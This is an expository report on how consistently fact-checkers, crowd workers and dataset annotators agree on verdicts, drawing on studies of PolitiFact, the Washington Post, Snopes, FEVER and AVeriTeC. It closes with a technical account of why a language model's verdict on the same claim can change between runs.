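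A threshold also has to suit its purpose. Krippendorff wanted to know whether coded data could support a statistical conclusion, and Landis and Koch wanted a common vocabulary for describing results. Neither set out to define how consistent a fact-checker should be. The consistency required may well differ between a newsroom that uses a model to sort a thousand claims for human review and a reader who asks about one claim and believes the reply.

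## How often fact-checking outlets agree in their published verdicts

Because fact-checking outlets choose their own claims, researchers measure agreement by searching the archives for claims that two or more outlets happened to check, rather than by giving every outlet the same list. They then convert the ratings to a common scale and count how many match.

Comparisons of fact-checkers' verdicts seem to contradict one another. One found agreement of 95% or more, another found "little agreement", and a third found a single contradiction among 749 pairs of verdicts. Much of this spread comes from different rules for counting agreement. The last two reached opposite conclusions about American fact-checkers, but their shares of identical ratings were fairly close, at 64% and 70%.

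### Accurate or inaccurate

The highest agreement figures come from communication scholar Michelle Amazeen, who compared fact-checks of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* breaks the results down by outlet.

| Outlets that checked the claim | Claims, 2008 | Agreement | Claims, 2012 | Agreement |
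|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck.org, the Post and PolitiFact | 6 | 100% | 17 | 100% |
| FactCheck.org and the Post | 9 | 100% | 49 | 98% |
| The Post and PolitiFact | 2 | 100% | 19 | 95% |
| FactCheck.org and PolitiFact | 36 | 98% | 12 | 100% |

These percentages imply only about three disagreements in 150 claims. But Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so One Pinocchio and Four Pinocchios would count as a match. She told Poynter (2017) that she did this because she had earlier found little correspondence between the PolitiFact and Post scales. FactCheck.org gives no ratings, so it would have been hard to include in a finer comparison anyway.

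Chance accounts for only part of the agreement. *Blind Spots* (Amazeen, 2012) found that more than three quarters of the claims that FactCheck.org and PolitiFact evaluated in the 2008 advertisements were inaccurate to some degree. Two outlets that each answered "inaccurate" 75% of the time at random would match on 62.5% of claims, so 98% agreement gives a κ of 0.95. Inaccurate claims may have been more common among those that both outlets checked. If 95% of those claims were inaccurate, the same 98% would give a κ of 0.79, which is still high. The outlets therefore reliably agreed on whether a claim in an advertisement was inaccurate, but the figures don't show whether they agreed on how inaccurate it was. By the same measure, a model whose verdicts on a claim varied between One and Four Pinocchios would count as perfectly consistent.

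Amazeen's work on consistency became part of an argument about whether fact-checking is a sound method. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat several facts in a statement as one and rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet. They argued that fact-checkers assume political facts are never open to interpretation. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from organisations that don't fact-check regularly, and offered a study showing high consistency between fact-checkers. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers with the same political biases would also agree.

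Uscinski is right that agreement can't establish accuracy, but the possibility that fact-checkers are biased is not evidence that they are. High agreement also counts against the criticism that their verdicts are arbitrary, because arbitrary verdicts would not match 98% of the time.

The complaint about bundled facts has more direct support. In *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, Nieminen and Sankari (2021) examined a random sample of 858 PolitiFact articles and found that 279 (33%) gave a single rating to a statement containing more than one claim. Another 92 rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a vague claim or one about the future (some articles may have had both problems). They judged PolitiFact to have done well overall. But when claims are bundled, outlets can agree on every fact and still disagree about the rating. Suppose a politician says that an opponent is an ex-convict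 and an immigrant, and only the second part is true. One outlet might rate the statement Half True and another False, depending on which part each considered more important.

### Five levels or two

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used a five-level scale to compare PolitiFact's and the Post's ratings of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. In the abstract of her draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), she reports a κ of 0.52 and calls this "much lower than what is acceptable for social scientific coding".

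The published version is Lim (2018), *Checking how fact-checkers check*. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which built on Lim's data, describes the sample as 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post. Two people compared the titles and found 77 claims that both outlets had checked. According to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, the outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77, or 64%, and κ was 0.47. These secondhand figures are at least compatible, since together they imply chance agreement of 31%, which is plausible for five labels that the outlets used unevenly. According to Lim's abstract, the outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less in the middle, around Half True and Mostly False.

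The draft attracted most attention for Lim's statement that 14 of 70 statements had "completely opposite ratings". One headline was that even fact-checkers can't agree on what is true. Poynter went through her tables, which listed 71 claims, and found none that one outlet gave the top rating and the other gave either of the bottom two.

The "opposite" ratings appeared only after Lim split the scale between Half True and Mostly False, where the outlets disagreed most. All seven were pairs of ratings one step apart, including the four of Mostly False and Two Pinocchios mentioned earlier and three of Half True and Three Pinocchios.

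Poynter was right that "opposite" was the wrong word, but in its recount, 15 pairs fell on different sides of the cut, and only seven of those were adjacent ratings. The other eight must have been combinations such as Half True with Four Pinocchios or Mostly True with Three Pinocchios, which are substantial differences on a five-level scale. Depending on the definition, the rate of disagreement between the same two outlets could be anywhere from zero to more than a third.

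| What counts as a disagreement | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top rating against either of the bottom two | 0 of 71 | 0% |
| Different sides of the cut, at least two steps apart | 8 of 71 | 11% |
| Different sides of the cut | 15 of 71 | 21% |
| Any difference on five levels (2018 version) | 28 of 77 | 36% |

Reducing the rating scale to two labels removed the smaller disagreements between verdicts on the same side of the cut and made the remaining ones sound worse. It created no new disagreements, because merging labels never does.

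All but the first of these counts also depend heavily on how the two scales are matched. Lim paired One Pinocchio with Mostly True, Two with Half True, and so on. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that this was too rigid. She thought One Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to either Half True or Mostly False. Under her rule, the four claims rated Mostly False and Two Pinocchios would count as agreements. But letting each rating match two others also makes chance matches more common, so a percentage calculated that way is comparable only with a model's score under the same rule.

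If the scales line up as Lim assumed, and at most two neighbouring labels could be correct for any claim, the eight wider gaps imply that the outlets' average error rate on the shared claims was at least 5.6%.

Converting ratings gets harder with more outlets and languages. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) draws on ClaimReview, a standard format in which outlets publish their verdicts for search engines and social platforms to read. The paper sorts a sample of 214,646 fact-checks in 51 languages into False, True and Not Clear, counting Misleading as False and Missing Context as Not Clear. But outlets can use either label for an accurate statement that leaves a false impression, so two outlets could reach the same conclusion and have their verdicts put in different categories.

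*Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) instead uses four categories (False, Partly False, True and Unratable) and assigns each label to one according to its source's own definitions. *VeriTaS* (2026), a collection of about 36,000 fact-checked claims for testing automated systems, scores the truth of a claim and the completeness of its context separately, with two more scores for whether any images or video are authentic and correctly described. Separate scores should handle the Misleading and Missing Context problem better than a list of equivalent labels. However, AI models assign them from the fact-checking article, so the scores also depend on how the models interpret it.

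### Finding the same claim in two archives

Lim's 77 claims are a small sample, and matching claims by hand is slow. Lee and colleagues used a program to compare 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all from January 2016 to August 2022. The program scored the similarity of two claims from 0 to 1 according to the words they shared, giving more weight to rarer words. It paired each Snopes claim with the most similar PolitiFact claim if the score was at least 0.5.

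The researchers matched 749 Snopes claims (6.4%) to claims checked by PolitiFact. When they counted Pants on Fire as False, 521 of the pairs (69.6%) had identical ratings. Merging True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False raised the number to 556 (74.2%). Matching PolitiFact's claims to Snopes's instead gave almost the same percentages.

The 69.6% is compatible with Lim's 64%, which is based on only 77 claims and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 74%. Lee and colleagues nevertheless concluded that agreement was high, because they examined by hand the 228 pairs with different ratings and judged only one to be a real contradiction.

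| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Share of the 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | 43% |
| The outlets focused on different things | 59 | 26% |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | 25% |
| Snopes checked too early to reach a verdict | 13 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0.4% |

The first row reflects Snopes labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which have no PolitiFact equivalent. An example from the third row is a Snopes article confirming that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The program matched it with a PolitiFact article about a claim that only one person had died. Snopes rated the first claim True and PolitiFact rated the second False, so the two verdicts are consistent.

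The one contradiction was over whether Ben Carson, the former presidential candidate, had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. He had written in a 2014 column that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and have his citizenship revoked. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated it Mostly False.

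The headline figure of one contradiction in 749 is problematic because Lee and colleagues reviewed only the pairs that disagreed, and a quarter of those turned out not to be about the same claim. They had no reason to notice similar mismatches among the 521 agreeing pairs, because two different rumours that were both rated false would count as agreement.

Many of the agreeing pairs were probably false matches. In a test on Lim's hand-matched data, the program had a precision of 0.75, so a quarter of the pairs it proposed were wrong. Lee and colleagues had used the same data to choose the method and the cut-off, which tends to inflate the test score. The program also had far more chances to make false matches in the full archives, where each Snopes claim had more than ten thousand possible matches.

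Removing the 57 known false matches raises the share of identical ratings from 69.6% to 75%. If a quarter of the agreeing pairs, about 130, were also false matches, removing them would bring the share back to 70%. The program also missed 31% of the true matches in the test. It compared words, so the missed pairs were probably ones the outlets had phrased differently, and those pairs could well agree at a different rate.

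"Contradiction" is also a very narrow standard. It excludes the 59 mismatched pairs in which the outlets focused on different things. For example, Snopes gave False to the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. PolitiFact agreed that salaries hadn't changed since 2009 but chose Mostly False, because Congress had increased the budgets for lawmakers' offices. That explanation is reasonable, but any count that keeps False and Mostly False separate would still treat the pair as a mismatch. Merging neighbouring labels removed only 35 mismatches of all kinds, so at least 24 of the 59 pairs must have had verdicts that were further apart.

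Excluding the false matches, the pairs involving Snopes' extra labels and the cases Snopes had checked too early gives a fairer figure of 90% agreement (521 agreements and 60 disagreements). Also removing a quarter of the agreeing pairs as likely false matches lowers it to 87%. Both figures may still be too high, since Snopes might tend to use its extra labels for awkward claims that would have caused disagreement on an ordinary scale.

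These percentages don't correct for agreement by chance. In the 51-language sample, 76.3% of verdicts were False, 19.4% were Not Clear and 4.3% were True. Two outlets giving verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 62% of the time. Chance agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact is probably lower, because Snopes rated a claim True or Mostly True in 29% of its articles and PolitiFact did so in 11%. But Lee and colleagues don't report κ, and their 74% agreement after merging is less impressive than it would be with an even mix of true and false claims.

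### What the outlets choose to check

According to Lim's abstract, both outlets checked only one statement in ten. That figure seems to count each shared claim twice, once for each outlet, since the 77 shared claims account for 154 of the 1,503 fact-checks, or 10%. They make up 6.5% of PolitiFact's list and 24% of the Post's. Most verdicts at each outlet have no counterpart at the other, so a comparison of their archives has to leave them out.

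Claims checked by more than one outlet could be easier to rate than the rest, if outlets mostly choose the same obvious falsehoods, or harder, if they mostly choose the same ambiguous statements by politicians. Lim, who studied statements by candidates, suggests that politicians' deliberate ambiguity contributes to disagreement. Snopes covers a wider range of topics, including internet rumours, which may help explain why Lee and colleagues found slightly more identical ratings.

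During Donald Trump's first term, the Washington Post's fact-checkers tried to record every false or misleading claim he made, and recorded 30,573. This gave Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) an unusually large overlap between outlets to study in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. They searched the Post's database for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them. The matching was uncertain even by hand, because the two coders initially disagreed about whether 37 of the statements had a match.

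For 109 statements that the researchers had ratings for from both outlets, the correlation between PolitiFact's ratings and the Washington Post's Pinocchios was 0.45. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none. Most of the differences were one category wide, and six were two. Pants on Fire statements nearly always got Four Pinocchios, while Half True statements got anything from two to four. When Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him Four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact chose Half True because he had received an award for donating land in New York State.

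The 0.45 is a correlation, not an agreement rate, so it isn't comparable to a κ of 0.47. A constant difference in harshness doesn't affect a correlation. If the Post were always one step harsher than PolitiFact, the correlation would be 1 even though no two ratings matched. Correlations also tend to shrink when the data cover only part of a scale. The Post's database had nothing below Two Pinocchios, so the correlation across the full scales may be higher than 0.45.

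The missing part of the scale causes a bigger problem for the paper's other main finding, "nearly complete agreement" on whether statements were true or false. The Post's database contained only statements that the Post had already judged false or misleading, so a statement that PolitiFact called False and the Post considered true wouldn't be in it. The 116 statements that the researchers couldn't find may include such disagreements, as well as statements that the Post never looked at.

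Markowitz and colleagues partly tested the reverse case. PolitiFact had rated 64 Trump statements True or Mostly True, and only one, rated Mostly True, appeared in the Post's database. This is encouraging, but they searched only for verbatim matches to these statements and could have missed paraphrases.

They also randomly selected 100 of PolitiFact's Trump fact-checks and looked for the same statements at two other outlets. FactCheck.org had checked 21 of them and Snopes eight, and the outlets never disagreed about whether a statement was true or false. But FactCheck.org usually drops a claim that appears to be true, so its archive has much the same gap as the Post's. Finding no disagreements in 21 statements is also compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 13%.

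Outlets can also differ in which questions they address. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) examined how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post had handled three disputed subjects: whether climate change is real, how much racism affects American life and what harm the national debt does. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. This suggests that agreement can depend on the subject, but three subjects are too few to establish a general agreement rate.

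All these agreement figures come from American outlets, and most concern American politics. Lee and colleagues also collected articles from the Australian Associated Press, but fewer than 1% of its claims matched claims at Snopes or PolitiFact. Logically, a company that combines human fact-checkers with AI, shared 9.6% of its American claims with PolitiFact. Lee and colleagues compared ratings only for Snopes and PolitiFact, which had far more articles.

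Comparisons in other countries should be getting easier. *FACTors* (2025), a paper presenting a new dataset of fact-checks, notes that as the number of fact-checking organisations grows, they are more likely to investigate the same claims. ClaimReview holds more than 250,000 evaluated claims from hundreds of outlets. Two outlets in the same country are probably the best place to start, because they're more likely to check the same claims and have access to the same evidence.

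### Timing and shared sources

Two outlets that check the same claim may not have the same evidence. On April 9, 2021, Snopes looked into a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack, and rated it Unproven. Three days later PolitiFact rated it False. This was one of the 13 pairs that Lee and colleagues attributed to timing. Counting it as a disagreement between the outlets would be misleading if Snopes would also have rated the rumour False on April 12.

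PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the Snopes article but reached a different verdict, so reading another outlet's work doesn't always produce agreement. It probably does more often than not, because the second reporter can reuse the earlier article's sources and argument. Outlets can also find the same evidence separately. Graves and Amazeen point out that fact-checkers generally rely on recognised independent authorities, often official or academic sources. If two outlets consult the same government table, their agreement shows that they read it the same way, but it is little independent evidence that the table is right.

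Neither Lee and colleagues nor Markowitz and colleagues separated the cases in which one outlet had cited the other. Doing so would help show how much of the agreement is independent. Researchers could compare the match rate for later articles that cite an earlier verdict with the rate for those that don't, although a reporter can also read a fact-check without citing it.

Markowitz and colleagues ran a small independent check. The four of them investigated ten statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked, without using published fact-checks as sources, and answered true, false or uncertain. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three of them gave the same answer and the fourth believed the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. Pairwise agreement was therefore 90%, but both outlets had already found all ten statements to be at least partly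 false or misleading.

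## How often people agree when given the same claims to rate

Researchers can avoid the selection and matching problems of published fact-checks by giving every rater the same list of claims. In two studies of this kind, professional fact-checkers reached a κ of about 0.4, a little below the 0.47 between PolitiFact and the Post.

### Panels of professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three fact-checkers from the freelancing site Upwork. Together, the three had logged more than 2,000 hours of fact-checking work. They all rated the same 207 news articles, drawn from a larger set supplied by Facebook. Facebook's algorithms had favoured posts that were about civic or health topics, seemed likely to be false or were spreading widely. The fact-checkers read each article in full, researched its central claim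 online and chose True, Misleading, False or Not sure. They also scored it on seven scales, such as accuracy and reliability, which the researchers averaged into one rating.

The three fact-checkers gave the same label to 49.3% of the articles. Only two agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Pairwise agreement was therefore 63%, and Fleiss' κ was 0.38. If each article had exactly one correct label, these splits would mean the fact-checkers were wrong at least 20% of the time on average.

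On the averaged scales, the average correlation between pairs of fact-checkers was 0.69 for nonpolitical articles, 0.56 for political ones and 0.62 overall. The three pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.81, so two of them must have been near the bottom of that range to average 0.62. This means two of the fact-checkers agreed closely and the third differed more from both. A different third fact-checker might have changed the result noticeably, although four professional journalists who rated the same articles had a similar average correlation of 0.67.

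In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), fact-checkers from leading national media organisations rated popular news articles within about two days of publication. Most articles had five raters, who chose "True", "False or misleading" or "Could not determine". Fleiss' κ was 0.42. Raters did not have to choose between false and misleading, an obvious source of disagreement, so it is surprising that κ was hardly higher than in the Upwork panel. But the articles were different, and fact-checkers have less evidence when a story is new.

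The Washington Stand cites the study's supplementary material for a unanimity rate of 44.62% on 265 articles, and presents both studies as evidence that fact-checking is subjective. That rate isn't directly comparable with the Upwork panel's 49.3%, because five people are less likely to be unanimous than three. If every article had five raters, a unanimity rate of 44.62% would allow pairwise agreement of up to 78%. The κ of 0.42 means pairwise agreement was at least 61%, because chance agreement with three labels can't be less than a third. These fact-checkers therefore agreed about as often as the Upwork panel, and possibly more often.

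### Crowds

Allen and colleagues also recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 20 of the articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence, and half of the participants also saw the name of the publisher's website. Participants spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. The researchers averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

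When the publisher was shown, the average rating from eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, not significantly lower than the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers. With 22 people the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

This comparison favours the crowd because the 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd's figures are correlations with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less affected by any one person's quirks. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the three would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. By that standard, the 22 people did well for so little effort but did not outperform a professional. Allen and colleagues caution that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

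Individual crowd workers agree much less than fact-checkers do. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) collected ratings of 60 statements about COVID-19, ten from each of PolitiFact's six categories. Ten workers rated each statement on PolitiFact's scale. They had to look for evidence with a search engine that excluded PolitiFact's pages, give a link and explain their answer. Their agreement (α) was between 0.15 and 0.30. Depending on the workers' political views, 13% to 21% of their ratings exactly matched PolitiFact's, and about 17% would match by guessing.

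Averaging made these judgments much more consistent. When the researchers repeated the task a month later with new workers, the correlation between the two rounds was only 0.33 for individual ratings but 0.87 for the averages of ten workers. The second figure is close to the correlation of about 0.83 expected from averaging ten independent raters whose individual ratings correlate at 0.33. A human agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes single people or groups.

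### Annotators of fact-checking datasets

Researchers who build datasets for testing automated fact-checking pay annotators to label claims, and usually have some claims labelled more than once to measure agreement. The annotators' κ values are higher than those of the professional panels, but the annotators' task is often narrower.

In *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators turned Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 short claims, changing the meaning of many. They then labelled the claims Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The software showed them the introductions of relevant Wikipedia pages, and they could add others. Five annotators labelled each claim in a random sample of 7,506, and their agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.68.

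Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, gave annotators a narrower task to build a dataset called SciFact. Annotators with a background in life sciences or language technology read one scientific claim and the abstract of one research paper, then decided whether the abstract supported the claim, refuted it or gave too little information. When 232 of these pairs were labelled a second time, agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.75 (Cohen's κ). This figure measures agreement about what an abstract implies. Wadden and colleagues point out that deciding whether a scientific claim is true would require a systematic review by a team of experts.

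The claims in *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) are closer to ordinary fact-checking. The dataset contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. An annotator read the organisation's article, broke its reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages, using a search tool meant to exclude anything published after the claim. The annotator then labelled the claim Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking. The last label includes statements that are technically true but leave out important context.

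A second group of annotators repeated this work for 100 claims, and the paper's main agreement figure is a Randolph's free-marginal κ of 0.619. This measure sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels, or 0.25 here, which implies that the annotators agreed on 71% of claims. Fleiss' κ for the same verdicts was lower, at 0.503, because most claims were Refuted, which made a random match more likely. Schlichtkrull and colleagues preferred the free-marginal version because they considered it more suitable for unbalanced data, but like AC1, it can be high even when the verdicts don't depend on the claims.

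The 71% figure may overstate how often people agree, because the annotators had the same fact-checking article to guide them and the researchers had already removed some of the most contentious claims. Before a claim entered the dataset, a different annotator had to reach the same verdict from the collected evidence alone. About a quarter of the claims in the dataset had failed this check once before passing, and the researchers discarded claims that failed twice.

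| Study | Raters per item | Labels | Evidence | κ | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | 3 professionals | 4 | Own research | 0.38 (Fleiss) | 63% |
| Aslett and colleagues | 4 to 6 professionals | 3 | Own research | 0.42 (Fleiss) | 61% to 78% |
| Schlichtkrull and colleagues, AVeriTeC | 2 annotators | 4 | Fact-check article and web search | 0.50 (Fleiss) | 71% |
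| Thorne and colleagues, FEVER | 5 annotators | 3 | Wikipedia introductions | 0.68 (Fleiss) | About 80% |
| Wadden and colleagues, SciFact | 2 annotators | 3 | One abstract | 0.75 (Cohen) | About 84% |

The percentages for FEVER and SciFact are estimates, worked out from κ and the mix of labels in each dataset.

### The same person asked twice

Figures for intra-rater agreement, which is how consistently one person rates the same item more than once, are much harder to find. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported it. Measuring it takes extra time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeating a task can also make annotators careless or tired.

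Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, then repeat the labelling two weeks later. The task closest to fact-checking was entailment, which means deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Agreement between different people | Agreement with own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
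| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one text support or contradict another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Overall, two people disagreed on 33.3% of items, and the same person asked twice gave different answers on 25.8%. More than three quarters of the apparent disagreement between people could therefore come from people answering inconsistently. For entailment, the share is about two thirds.

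These figures probably overstate how inconsistently people rate ordinary material, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Some of the workers may also have been inattentive. Still, the overall figure is close to the 74.5% that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found for hate speech labels over a similar period (*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, 2023).

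Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which people agreed with themselves less when more time passed between ratings. The interval grew from a few minutes to a few days in one experiment, and from a week to a month in the other. A retest in the same session may therefore partly measure memory. Over longer periods, raters can also change their minds for good reasons. One annotation practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that people's understanding of a concept changes as they label more data.

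There is no known comparable retest of professional fact-checkers. Roitero and colleagues invited crowd workers back in later months, but generally gave them different statements. Aslett and colleagues had members of the public rate the same article twice, but encouraged them to search online in between. Among those who had correctly rated a false or misleading article, 17.6% changed their answer to true. That figure reflects the effect of searching as well as any changes people would have made without it.

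The panel studies give a rough lower limit on how often professional fact-checkers agree with their own earlier verdicts. Fact-checkers whose standards stay the same over time should, on average, match their own earlier verdicts at least as often as they match each other's. For the Upwork panel, that puts self-agreement somewhere between 63% and 100%.

### Evidence, training and discussion

Supplying evidence probably raises agreement, but the studies in the table can't separate that effect from the effect of easier claims. FEVER and SciFact supplied evidence, but they also used short claims containing a single fact, and annotators created many of the false claims by altering true ones. Wadden and colleagues do mention that earlier attempts to label claims against full documents had low agreement, which was one of their reasons for using abstracts.

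Aslett and colleagues show how raters who do their own searches can find different evidence. One false or misleading article in their study warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable news site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Across all the false and misleading articles, 77% of searches that copied the headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Giving all raters the same pages would remove this source of disagreement.

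Training often works by teaching raters a convention. For example, Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NotEnoughInfo when the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Annotators who know this rule will agree more often, but someone who hasn't read the guidelines could just as sensibly call the claim refuted.

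The benefits of training can also fade. In *Building a comprehensive syntactic and semantic corpus of Chinese clinical texts* (2016), agreement about how medical terms were related rose from 0.765 to 0.843 over three rounds of training, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.772 during the main work. Agreement on identifying the terms themselves fell only slightly, from 0.927 at the end of training to 0.922.

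Practice may also increase agreement. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which revisits the COVID-19 experiment, reports higher agreement in batches made up only of returning workers and attributes this to experience. But the workers who chose to return may have been more careful from the start.

Panel members can reach a shared verdict through discussion, as they usually do at PolitiFact, but may still disagree the next time they work alone. Allen and colleagues had their three fact-checkers rate 20 articles as a trial and discuss any substantial disagreements, which turned out to reflect reasoned differences rather than misunderstandings or sloppy work. The fact-checkers then rated the other 187 articles independently, and κ for the full set was only 0.38. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether κ would have been lower without the discussions.

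### Ambiguous claims and careless ratings

Some disagreement comes from claims that have more than one reasonable reading. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of FEVER's claims as too vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered." They also discuss "David Beckham was with United," which most football fans would take to mean Manchester United, though the sentence doesn't say so. Removing such claims raises agreement, but the claims people submit to a fact-checker will still include them.

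*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers should keep these differences in their data instead of reducing every item to one correct label. Evidence from entailment tasks suggests that many of the differences are more than noise. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but they chose just one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation came from annotators who each gave a clear answer but disagreed with one another. Labels varied even on 12 items that an earlier group had labeled unanimously, so unanimity in a small group doesn't prove that an item is clear.

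Annotators can also choose the same label while understanding the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined the explanations that annotators gave for their labels and found this in about 13% of the data.

One test found little support for using repeat ratings to separate ambiguity from differences of opinion. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that when people disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the cause is probably a real difference of perspective. When they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. They agreed poorly on the categories, with κ between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and the categories they settled on did not predict whether raters agreed with one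 another or with their own earlier answers.

Questions with obvious answers are a better way to detect carelessness. Roitero and colleagues gave each worker one clearly true statement and one clearly false one, and rejected anyone who rated the false statement as more truthful. They also required at least ten seconds per judgment. About 19% of the people who started the task failed these checks too many times. Agreement among those who passed was still low, so gross carelessness can't fully explain the disagreement, though someone who was only slightly inattentive could still pass.

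Allen and colleagues compared random pairs of articles, one that most fact-checkers had called true and one that they hadn't. A crowd of 26 people who knew the publishers rated the first article higher 86% of the time. Crowds did so 90% to 92% of the time for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but 74% to 78% of the time for the rest. The disputed articles may have been harder for everyone. A two-to-one majority is also less reliable than a unanimous verdict, so the third fact-checker may have been right in some of the cases counted as crowd errors.

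## How often a model repeats its own verdict

A model is much easier to retest than a person. A researcher can send it the same claim a hundred times in an afternoon, and if any memory feature is off, each run starts with no record of the others. Studies of models' self-consistency are therefore easier to find than studies of whether fact-checkers repeat their own verdicts, though many of the model studies use tasks that only resemble fact-checking.

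### Why an identical request can give a different verdict

The best-known cause of changed verdicts is random sampling. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A token with score s has a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature, so a lower temperature favors the highest-scoring tokens more strongly.

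Suppose that a model answers with a single word and, at a temperature of 1, picks False 80% of the time and True 20%. Changing the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | False | True | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Token scores can't be divided by a temperature of zero, so at that setting the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Researchers call this greedy decoding.

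Many current models reason before answering, and random choices at hundreds of points in that reasoning can affect the label. On the 77-cent claim, a model might start from the Census figure in one run and answer Mostly True, but start from the narrower gap in hourly pay in another and answer Mixed.

Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical runs, because the tokens' scores can change slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which it adds the numbers behind each score. These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are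 almost tied for the highest score, but a long piece of reasoning may well contain a few near ties.

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) describes output at temperature zero as deterministic "at least theoretically". In practice, it can be nearly deterministic. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) used greedy decoding for two models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, and the researchers stopped running repeated attempts because the results were nearly equivalent. The replies of the twelve other models in the test varied between attempts.

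The remaining causes lie outside the model's calculations. A search engine may return different pages from one day to the next, or the same page with new text. The company may also replace the model behind a chatbot, or change the hidden instructions that accompany each request, without telling users. But a company may also store and reuse replies, which would make a model look more consistent than it is. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models partly for this reason.

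| Cause of a changed verdict | Does a temperature of zero remove it? | Other precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Yes | None needed |
| Numerical differences | No | Use software that always adds in the same order |
| Different reasoning paths | Only if sampling caused them | Fix the numerical differences too |
| Changed search results | No | Give every run the same saved pages |
| Model updates | No | Request a dated version of the model |

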